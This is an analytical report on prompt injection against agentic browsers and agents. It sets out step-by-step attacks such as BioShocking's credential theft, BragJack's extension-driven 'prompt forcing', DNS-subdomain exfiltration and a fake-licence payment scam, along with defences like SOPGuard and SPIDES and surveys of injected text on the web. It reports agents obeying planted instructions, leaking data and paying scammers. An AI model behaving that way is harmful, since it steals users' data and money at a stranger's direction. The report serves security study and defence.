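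OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The objection is partly fair, because when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether agents would follow a page's instructions, the user's prompt asked the agents to do so. That gave the page more authority than a stranger's text normally has. Only Atlas in agent mode simply complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. But the researchers were testing what an injection could reach, and other teams had already shown that injections could succeed against these products.

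The table leaves out the risk that Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame, because it is an extension with access to every site. In a harmless test, it changed the background colour of a frame from another site. An attacker who hijacked the extension could do almost anything the site's own code can do.

Data could also cross between sites through the agent's memory. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from earlier pages and conversations. If one of those pages had contained a false claim, it could have ended up in the list without any prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing page with a false telephone number for the user's bank. The agent may recognise the page as fraudulent at the time but repeat the number weeks later.

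The tests recorded what each agent did, but often didn't show whether it was unable to do something or only unwilling. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to persuade an unwilling model. In early experiments, Atlas without agent mode sometimes included frames in its summaries, but later it consistently left them out, which suggests that its restriction came from the model.

The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied by publication. The paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise proceeding with caution on their website, especially with Claude for Chrome.

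### Four zones and four ways across

In January 2026, Trail of Bits had published a more general account of the problem, based on its security assessments of several agentic browsers. It divides the system into four trust zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each a separate zone), and the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages. Data can cross between zones in four harmful ways:

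- **Injection:** outside text enters the chat. In the two-tab example, this happens when the agent reads the forum post.
- **Context in:** private data from a website enters the chat, as when the agent reads the bank balance.
- **Context out:** data leaves the chat in a request that an attacker can observe, such as the forum reply.
- **Reverse context in:** the chat changes something on a website or in the user's browser.

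In one example of the last, a malicious page got the agent to open a login link for an account the attacker controlled. This silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where they might enter private information, thinking the account was their own.

To steal data, an attacker must combine injection, context in and context out, as in the earlier attacks through email. The testers found ways to send data out even when a browser allowed only certain websites. They had the agent look up a non-existent subdomain of an allowed site, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. Anyone watching unencrypted DNS lookups could read the data.

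Trail of Bits proposed applying the same-origin policy to the agent's chat by keeping a list of every origin that has contributed text:

- With no origins on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it may send none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

This would stop the two-tab attack, since the agent could send nothing after reading both tabs. But it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then buying from the cheaper one. It also wouldn't prevent attacks that stay within one origin. Trail of Bits demonstrated one in which a direct message on Instagram led the agent to collect the user's contacts and leak them through Instagram's chat.

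Trail of Bits didn't name the products it tested because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement in which researchers and a maker agree on when to publish. Users therefore couldn't tell whether their browser had been tested or whether its maker had fixed it.

### BioShocking: a puzzle that led to a password

Brave's Chaikin and Sahib had called indirect injection a "systemic challenge" for AI browsers in October 2025, and security firms began running the same attack against many of them. In June 2026 LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, after a video game whose hero accepts a false reality:

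1. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on the attacker's web page.
2. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the agent learns to give them.
3. The next step sends the agent to another page to copy some text. The link redirects to the user's private GitHub project, where the user is logged in.
4. The agent copies the login details stored there and enters them as its next answer, which gives them to the attacker.

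The attack worked on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. LayerX tested it with a harmless file in a test account. LayerX thinks the agents stopped applying their safety rules because they treated the situation as a game. That may be right, but LayerX reported no success rates and no test of the same redirect without the puzzle. A redirect to Gmail had already worked against Comet without a game in the Trail of Bits audit.

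LayerX sent its first report to Perplexity on 20 October 2025. According to LayerX, Perplexity closed the report without acting, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic attempted a fix that failed, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported the same outcomes and said that Infosecurity Magazine had asked each company for its own account.

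At the Black Hat conference in 2026, Zenity Labs showed that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post could hijack Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Unlike the earlier demonstration, this one did not need a puzzle.

### BragJack: an attack through an extension

BragJack, which Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed in September 2026, begins with a malicious extension that the user has already installed, whereas the attacks above all begin with content that the agent reads. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), each assistant has a component inside the browser that can see the screen or take actions, and a model on the company's servers directs that component. The component accepts commands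 from one trusted web page, such as Google's Gemini site.

The extension used two common permissions, one for changing web pages and another for changing network traffic, to put its own code into the trusted page and send commands from there. Weizman calls this "Prompt Forcing", according to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. The extension supplies the entire prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to get an instruction past the model's defenses.

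An extension that can change web pages is already dangerous, but it isn't supposed to control the browser itself. BragJack let it do so, with different results in each product:

| Product | What the extension gained | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone | $7,000 |
| Comet | Local files, screenshots, browsing history, control of the agent | $7,000 |
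| Edge | Control of the agent | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | $600 |

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, before Weizman described it publicly in March. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, rated 4.2, in July. The findings for the other three products come from Forever Security's account. The Hacker News reported no attacks outside Forever Security's demonstrations.

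The two kinds of attack need different fixes. BioShocking might fail if the model detected the trick, or if the browser asked the user before reading from a logged-in account. Fixing BragJack, like fixing the forged click in Claude for Chrome, means changing the software around the model so that extensions can't alter the trusted page. A company can do that with an ordinary software update, as Google and Microsoft did.

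### SOPGuard: asking before data crosses

Wang and colleagues first measured how often agents move private data between sites. In their test, SOPBench, the agent handles private information on one page, such as a bank's, and then visits an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms that contains an injection. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

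Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Running GPT-5.4, the open-source agentic browser BrowserOS leaked it in 3% to 42% of runs on Reddit and 81% to 100% on Google Forms, depending on the kind of data. The rate may have been higher on Google Forms because people normally fill in forms. Without an injection, BrowserOS never carried data between separate pages.

The agent leaked data without an attacker in one setup. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box, the agent always included the frame's content. Wang and colleagues count this as a violation, although a user who asks for everything on the page has arguably asked for the frame too.

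They then built SOPGuard into BrowserOS. In the two-tab example, it works as follows:

1. The agent reads the balance, and SOPGuard labels that text with the bank's origin.
2. The agent reads the forum post, which gets the forum's label.
3. The agent drafts a reply containing the balance. SOPGuard asks the model which earlier texts it drew on and gives the reply all of their labels.
4. Before the agent types the reply, SOPGuard compares the labels with the forum's origin. The bank's label doesn't match, so it stops and asks the user.

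SOPGuard asks the user for approval whenever the text is labeled with any origin other than that of the page that would receive it. The user then decides, as with ordinary copying and pasting.

SOPGuard reduced unapproved leaks on SOPBench to zero. It slowed BrowserOS by 2% to 6% but made no detectable difference to how many tasks the browser completed in four tests. Detecting the injections was much less effective. Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the contaminated pages, depending on the site. Several other detectors caught nearly all of these pages but raised many false alarms.

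The third step is the weak point, because SOPGuard relies on the model to identify the sources of its own output after it has read the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues tested injections meant to make the model label its reply as coming only from the forum. Handwritten injections hardly helped the attacker, and automatically improved ones raised the leak rate slightly but took many more attempts. Weaker models also make more labelling mistakes, which can let data through or cause needless questions to the user. The protection still depends on the user reading each question before clicking "approve".

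### SPIDES: tracking who wrote what and who may read it

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that origin is the wrong thing to check. They tested an attack in which a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Because the message and the profile are on the same site, SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. In an ordinary task that required copying a product name from one site to another, SOPGuard asked for approval in every run.

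With SPIDES, site owners instead add labels to a page's code that show whether they vouch for each part of the page and which sites may receive it. The user keeps a list of sites whose labels to trust, and SPIDES treats everything on any other site as untrusted and public. Zverev and colleagues build on ideas that predate agentic browser products, namely information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, and a two-model design that Willison proposed in April 2023.

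Suppose the user trusts both the bank and the forum to label their pages. The forum marks posts by its members as untrusted, and the bank marks the balance as readable only by the user and the bank:

1. SPIDES replaces the post and the balance with placeholders before the agent sees either page, so the planted instructions don't reach the agent.
2. If the task requires the post's contents, the agent can send them to a second model that has no tools. The answer comes back as another placeholder.
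3. If the agent has to read the post itself, it can ask SPIDES to reveal it. From then on, SPIDES treats everything the agent decides as possibly influenced by a stranger.
4. If the agent now tries to type the balance into the forum, SPIDES stops and asks the user, because the forum isn't on the balance's list of readers.

For an action that only sends data, such as typing into a form, the rule is

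allow if *P*ₜ or *P*ᶠ

*P*ₜ means that nothing untrusted has influenced the action, and *P*ᶠ means that the receiving site may read the data. An action that could use the user's account on a trusted site, such as pressing "submit", always needs *P*ₜ. If the user asks the agent to post the balance and the agent hasn't read the stranger's text, *P*ₜ holds and SPIDES allows the post without asking the user, whereas SOPGuard would ask.

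Zverev and colleagues tested both defences on 28 imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To make the test harsh, in most attacks they waited until the agent had read the attacker's instructions, then replaced its next actions with the attacker's choices, so a model's own resistance to the instructions couldn't help. The table combines their separate results for different kinds of task and attack.

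| Model | Attacks that succeed: no defence / SOPGuard / SPIDES | Tasks completed: no defence / SOPGuard / SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% / 58% / 0% | 91% / 93% / 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95% / 58% / 0% | 88% / 86% / 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% / 73% / 0% | 89% / 90% / 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% / 66% / 0% | 69% / 66% / 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% / 53% / 0% | 58% / 58% / 67% |

SOPGuard's results look far worse on this test than on its own benchmark, mainly because the test includes attacks it wasn't designed to stop. Nearly half of the attacks stay within one site, and half try to make the agent do something harmful rather than leak data.

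With SPIDES, task completion fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for the first three models. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with it, because Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the model when its input contained passwords or phishing messages, which SPIDES hid. The estimated price of a task roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42. SPIDES also required approval 1.84 times per completed task on average, against 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed that the user would always recognise an unsafe request, but real users won't always do so.

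The zero result also depends on sites labeling their content correctly. A forum that doesn't mark its members' posts as untrusted gives attackers a way in, and a bank that doesn't mark its balances as private leaves them exposed. Zverev and colleagues compare the work to adding accessibility labels, which many sites already do. But site owners would have to keep the security labels correct on pages that change constantly, and they have little reason to start before browsers use the labels. SPIDES also works only for agents that read a page's text and structure, not for those that use screenshots.

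### What Google built for Gemini

Google takes a different approach to isolation in Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Chrome aims to limit the agent to origins "related to the task at hand". If the user asks the agent to reply to a forum post, the bank's site is unrelated, so the agent should not be able to access it. That would stop the two-tab attack before the agent read the balance, without asking the user anything or requiring the bank to label its pages.

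When a task needs both sites, both belong in the set, and the limit alone doesn't determine which data may pass between them. SOPGuard and SPIDES try to determine that. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Chrome decides that a site is relevant, and whether a malicious page could influence the decision. In their tests, Gemini needed the user's permission to read other tabs but not to read frames from other sites, so the same agent could read both an advertisement and the page around it.

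## Attacks found on the open web

By early 2026 researchers had hijacked most of the leading browser agents, almost always using their own accounts and test pages. There is much less evidence about whether criminals did the same.

An injection harms a real user only if someone plants instructions on a page, an agent reads and obeys them, and the user loses something as a result. Planted text is evidence of only the first step, but news reports often treated it as evidence of all three. Google, for example, had searched only for planted text and had not examined what any agent did with it, but in April 2026 AI News (2026) credited it with finding that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) described attacks "now being executed against production AI systems".

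### Text planted on pages

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. It first looked for well-known prompt injection phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to classify each passage by its purpose and whether it seemed out of place on the page. People reviewed the results.

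Much of what remained was harmless. Some site owners asked AI systems to change their tone as a joke, or to add useful context to a summary. Others promoted their own business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data and several commands that would delete the user's files, but thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It saw few signs of the advanced data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

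Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), an academic study from the same month, does give counts. It covered about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, or 1.2 billion addresses. The researchers searched for 3,963 suspicious phrases and reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

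They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The table groups all 15,387 by apparent purpose, with some counted under more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
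| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues concluded that these injections mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web content in bulk, so most were probably not meant for browser agents. About half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. An agent that works from the page itself or from a screenshot would not normally see them.

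Site operators planted 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied, such as job adverts. Only 1.8% were in user comments and similar posts, which Brave had used against Comet.

Much of the injected text also predated agentic browsers, so it can't have been written in response to them. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved in October 2024, the month Anthropic released computer use, 65.8% already contained an injection. This figure covers only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it misses short-lived attacks.

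Both studies could miss the most dangerous attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and all private email, and researchers had used email for some of their most damaging demonstrations. A hostile site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send a crawler a clean page. Searching text for known phrases misses new wording and instructions inside images.

### What the security firms found

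Security firms looked for attacks in data from their own products and investigations. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, listed twelve cases and described another in more detail. That case was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden injections meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an ad checker in actual use.

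Some of the twelve listed cases were much less serious, such as a blog post about accessibility that instructed AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42's own article opens with a note instructing AI agents not to follow the commands it describes, so a count of instructions aimed at models would include some that are not attacks.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani reported ten live sites found by the security firm Forcepoint. One had a hidden comment telling an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 had already reported that site, so adding the two lists together would count it twice. Another of the ten had hidden text saying that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and telling them to write a poem about corn instead. The site's owner probably wrote that text, though Sewani attributes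 it to an attacker.

The firms' results differ from the academic study in three main ways:

- **Destructive commands.** Unit 42 classed 14.2% of its detections as attempts to destroy data. Khodayari and colleagues put only about 1% of theirs in the category for harmful commands. A security firm's data probably contains more hostile sites than a general crawl does, but Unit 42 gives no total, so its percentages are hard to interpret. It also gives two figures for attempts to get past content moderation, 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart.
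- **Visible text.** Unit 42 found that 37.8% of injections were in plain view. Khodayari and colleagues counted only about 5% of those in ordinary page elements as visible. Their definition may explain much of the gap, because they treated text as hidden if it had low contrast or fell outside the visible part of the page. A pale notice in a footer could count as hidden in their study and visible in Unit 42's.
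- **Organisation.** Sewani argued that repeated wording across sites suggested "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of injections, but no evidence of coordination. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, which could come from a single operator or a shared software setting. Repeated wording is therefore weak evidence of a criminal campaign. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* likewise concluded that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

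### Pages that agents read

Perplexity had better evidence that planted text was reaching agents. The BrowseSafe++ benchmark draws on pages that a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. Chen and colleagues started with about 603,000 pages that the agent's classifier had flagged and added others that matched a list of suspicious phrases. Removing duplicates left about 1.09 million pages, and a stricter check by three language models reduced these to 58,036, or 5.3%.

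An agent working for real users had therefore read tens of thousands of pages with apparent injections. The researchers don't report how many pages it read in total, so users can't work out from this count how often to expect one.

The agent also visited places that a public crawl mostly misses. About a quarter of the 32,187 real injections in the finished benchmark came from shared documents, email and social media.

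Attempted data theft was more common here than on the open web. The benchmark labels 6,887 injections as attempts to steal data. At most 6,488 of these are older, artificial examples, so at least 399 were real. Those 399 make up 1.2% of the real injections, about 15 times the share that Khodayari and colleagues found. Attackers may prefer private documents and mail because there is more to steal, but the two teams also used different labels, which could explain some of the difference. Some of the injections may be tests, since a researcher who plants instructions in a shared document and opens it with a browser agent leaves much the same record as a criminal.

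The dates seem at first to support the idea that attackers followed the products:

| Period | Distinct injections first seen | New combinations of method, placement and goal |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 |

The peak came in the quarter when Perplexity made Comet free to everyone. But each date records when the agent first encountered an injection, not when someone wrote it. An agent that starts reading the web will come across years of old text in its first few months, and it will find more as its number of users grows. The number of pages the researchers collected also varied from quarter to quarter.

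The attacks themselves changed somewhat in the later months. The share that tried to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% in late 2025 to 34.8% in the last period. Instructions in the style of InjecAgent, the 2024 academic test, accounted for 13 of the new combinations in 2026, more than any other type. Attackers may have been copying published research, or researchers may have been testing the browser with familiar examples.

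### What agents did with the text

None of these studies documents a real user's agent following instructions on an attacker's web page. BrowseSafe++ records what Perplexity's agent read but not what it did next. The evidence on whether agents follow such instructions comes from laboratory tests in which researchers gave models real injections.

Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of their injections to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 runs, and the smallest open models in 50 of 1,200.

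Models followed 3.9% of injections in plain text but only 1.1% in HTML, probably because HTML lets a model see that text was hidden. The rate was lowest when models received the server's full response, but many of them produced no usable answer from those long inputs. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so these results can't show whether an agent would have sent money or data.

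In Chen and colleagues' tests on seven agents, the original injections reached their goal in only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, but the rate rose to 31% to 95% when the automated attacker could revise them. The original injections therefore failed in large part because they were crude, and agents would be much less safe against attackers who put in more effort.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a scam that did involve more effort. It worked as follows:

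1. The scammer sets up a website with documentation for a fake programming package and fills it with search terms, so that it ranks highly in search results.
2. A developer asks an agent to solve a problem with the package, and the agent finds the site.
3. Hidden text and structured data, which search engines use to interpret a page, claim that an error will go away if the developer buys a $3 licence key.
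4. An agent that can make payments treats the purchase as part of the repair and pays by card or cryptocurrency.
5. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site displays a fake key.

The security firm Zscaler connected this site to nine others through ten GitHub projects. One of the nine had appeared in Unit 42's report as a separate case about running shoes. This link is better evidence of organised activity than shared wording, though the sites were still fairly simple.

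Zscaler then built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a test environment without real money. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. If the agent had needed its user's approval for every payment, the user could have refused.

### People who were harmed

As of December 2026, these studies had not identified anyone who lost money or data because a browser or computer-use agent followed an attacker's instructions on a web page. Zscaler came closest, with a scammer's cryptocurrency wallet that had received payments. Those payments were larger than the scam requested, so they may have come from earlier frauds. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it.

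The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that nobody has been harmed. Victims may not notice a hijacking, and an attack like ShadowLeak leaves no record on their employer's network. AI companies have the best records of what their agents did but publish little from them. Users would be more likely to notice an unexpected $5,000 payment, though, so thefts of that kind were probably uncommon.

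Confirmed thefts have come from other methods. The malicious Postmark package, for example, copied real users' emails without having to deceive a model.

In a much larger theft, hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance blamed a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). The company's AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October.

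The theft caused a real loss and an AI tool played a part in it, but it should not be counted as an attack on a browser agent. The hackers got in by deceiving people and tampering with software, and the AI tool was Binance's own. Even if they controlled that tool with planted text, the case would be weak evidence about the risk of sending an agent to a stranger's web page. It is closer to the US government's attack on ChatGPT agent, in which a hijacked agent helped the attackers exploit other weaknesses.

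## Did research follow the launches? Dates, counts and rival explanations

There are few signs of real victims, so crime is unlikely to explain why so many researchers took up agent hijacking. In a letter to CAISI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its list of threats to agents came from its own research and red teaming "rather than observed incidents", and called this the usual order for a technology at this stage. The launches are a more obvious explanation, and how soon the first attacks followed them seems to support it.

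### From launch to first attack

Researchers often give makers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, so the table lists the days from launch to the private report and to publication separately. These figures are upper limits because earlier demonstrations may have gone unnoticed.

| Product | Launch | Days to private report | Days to publication | Found by | Was the method known? | What the maker changed |
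|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | Unknown | 2 | HiddenLayer | Yes | Trained later models to resist injections |
| MCP | 25 November 2024 | Unknown | 127 | Invariant Labs | Partly, from ChatGPT plugins | Tightened access control but left tool descriptions to others |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | About 4 | 25 | Johann Rehberger | Mostly, but the leak through typing exploited Operator's own rules | The attack stopped working about two weeks after the report |
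| Comet | 9 July 2025 | 16 | 42 | Brave | Yes | Patched the flaw and later added confirmation requests |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | Not applicable | 0 | Anthropic | Yes | Added defences that halved the attack success rate |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | Unknown | 2 at most | People posting online | Yes | Retrained the agent in December 2025 |

The delay for Operator depends heavily on which date is used. Rehberger had a working attack within days, but the public couldn't read about it for more than three weeks. The 16-day figure for Comet is misleading because Trail of Bits, working under contract, had made similar attacks work three months before the launch. ChatGPT agent has no row in the table because CAISI had early access to it, so a delay counted from the public launch would mean little.

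Researchers could work this fast because they rarely had to invent a method. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, and treat how it reaches the model separately. On that view, a poisoned MCP tool and an instruction saved in an agent's memory are new routes for familiar attacks. The short delays are therefore good evidence that launches gave researchers new targets, but not that they supplied the basic idea for the attacks.

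### Why MCP took four months

Claude computer use could read strangers' text on the web from the day it launched. MCP was only a standard, so a poisoned tool couldn't harm many people until companies had added MCP to their applications, strangers had written servers, and users had installed them. Invariant Labs demonstrated its attack on Cursor, which is made by a different company from Anthropic, the creator of MCP.

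It was also less obvious where to look. Anyone can test a browser agent by putting a sentence on a web page, but most users don't see a tool's description. Still, Iqbal and colleagues had described the mechanism in ChatGPT's plugins in 2023, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain the delay.

The most likely explanation is that researchers respond to a product once people use it, and that people started using MCP months after its announcement. Adoption figures for the winter of 2024–25 would test this. OpenClaw, which also became popular well after its release, is a second case.

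### OpenClaw: first code, then fame, then attacks

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and was released without a large AI company behind it. According to Willison (2026), its first code appeared on 25 November 2025, and by 15 February 2026 it had 600 contributors and 196,000 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. It went viral around the end of January.

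The security firm DepthFirst found a serious flaw at about the same time. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* and the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), together explain how it worked:

1. The attacker prepares a link that contains the address of their own server.
2. The user clicks it. OpenClaw reads the address and connects to the server without asking.
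3. OpenClaw sends the server a token, which proves that the holder may control the agent.
4. The attacker uses the token to take over OpenClaw and run commands on the user's computer.

The attacker doesn't have to deceive a model. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, and MITRE published a record of it on 1 February, 68 days after OpenClaw's first code but within days of OpenClaw becoming famous.

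Academic papers soon followed. In March, *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) used OpenClaw as its case study, and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) drew on the project's security notices. In April, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reported 205 attack tests. When OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 mini, 2 of the 11 attempts to gain initial access to the computer succeeded. In a typical successful attack, the agent downloaded and ran a malicious program, as Claude had done in Rehberger's 2024 test.

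*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security notices that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day. *ASTELD* (2026) counted just over 100 for roughly the same months because it relies on outside trackers with different counting rules. Neither count can be fairly compared with counts for closed products such as Atlas, because anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code and the project publishes its own flaws.

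Research on OpenClaw followed a similar pattern. Papers that named the product and examined its particular weaknesses appeared within about two months of its becoming popular. But the release itself drew little notice, and researchers seem to have responded to the product's growing use, so "launch effect" is a slightly misleading name.

### What the publication counts can show

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and found that their number grew from 2023 onwards. If launches had created the field, the growth should have started after October 2024. The survey counts 31 papers for 2025 and 22 for the first four months of 2026.

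The start date is informative, but the later growth rate is hard to interpret because the survey's selection rules changed. The survey accepted papers from leading conferences regardless of citations, but other preprints (papers posted before formal publication) from 2024 or earlier needed at least 20 citations. That rule excludes many little-known early papers, so it exaggerates the later rise.

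The survey included newer preprints with few citations only if they covered a neglected area, meaning one with three papers or fewer. Prompt injection already had many papers, so a routine 2025 paper on hijacking a browser agent could be left out. Such omissions would hide the growth that a launch might cause. The two rules bias the trend in opposite directions, and the survey gives no way to tell which bias is larger.

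The sample is also small. Its yearly counts add up to 53 papers for January 2025 to April 2026, but the text elsewhere gives 44 for the same period. The search excluded most company reports and conference talks, so it would normally miss the first attacks reported by HiddenLayer, Rehberger and Brave. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same gap in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, which reviews 274 papers, all of them academic.

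Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) reviewed work from 2022 to 2025 in *LLM agents security duality* and also found rapid growth from 2023. They attribute it to the spread of autonomous agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents. That is plausible, but a rising count of papers doesn't show what caused the rise. Their survey also includes papers on using agents to defend or attack computer networks, so part of the growth is unrelated to hijacking.

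By May 2025, seven months after Claude computer use launched, *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) had found 124 relevant papers among more than 700 candidates from 2022 onwards. Research takes months to do and write up, so some of those papers were probably under way before the launch.

We can learn more about whether research followed the launches from what individual papers attacked than from how many there were. The ten papers below include work discussed earlier, three tests (WASP, RedTeamCUA and TRAP) cited in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), and a newer attack described in *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

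| Work | First posted | Main target | Commercial agent product as target or motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WIPI* | February 2024 | ChatGPT with browsing | Yes |
| *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* | June 2024 | Academic agents | No |
| *EIA* | September 2024 | SeeAct, an academic agent | No |
| WASP | April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model behind a product |
| RedTeamCUA | May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model behind a product |
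| *Mind the Web* | June 2025 | Browser agents, including Do Browser | Yes |
| *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* | 2025 | Agentic browsers | Yes, cites the Comet attack |
| TRAP | December 2025 | Six models, including GPT-5 | Models only |
| *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* | 2026 | Seven AI browsers and extensions | Yes |
| *WebTrap* | May 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.1 in a simulated browser | No |

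One of the three earlier papers involved a commercial product directly, as did three of the seven later ones. That isn't a meaningful difference in ten hand-picked papers. The middle group is the hardest to classify. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model Anthropic sold for computer use, so that launch may have influenced WASP, but researchers could also have chosen the model simply because it was one of the best available.

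Saban also cites BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviours for testing browser agents. It appeared in October 2024, the month of the Claude launch, so its researchers must have started before the product was public.

### Better models

Better models could have made agents both good enough to sell and worth hijacking. In Saban's tests, GPT-4o completed none of the longer browser tasks, even without an attack. The only hijacking recorded in those tasks was a false notice that the work was finished, on a task GPT-4o would have failed anyway. GPT-5.4 completed all the tasks in a comparable check.

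To separate this explanation from a launch effect, it helps to look at a field that the browser launches barely touched. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) counts published attacks on AI systems that control robots and other physical machines:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 30 |
| Defences | 0 | 3 | 8 | 27 | 23 |

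Papers on attacks against robots quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, even though Operator and Comet can't control robots. This suggests that much of the growth in agent security research would have happened without the browser products. But the numbers are small, and new systems in robotics could explain the increase there. Of the 58 robot attack papers, 25 concern models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. Some researchers may also have moved into robot security because browser agents had made agent security fashionable.

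OpenClaw is evidence that better models are not the whole explanation. It is a shell around other companies' models, and the April tests ran it on two different ones. Papers about OpenClaw in particular appeared just after it became popular, which better models alone would not explain. Model quality seems to explain why the whole field grew, while popularity better explains which agents researchers attacked and when.

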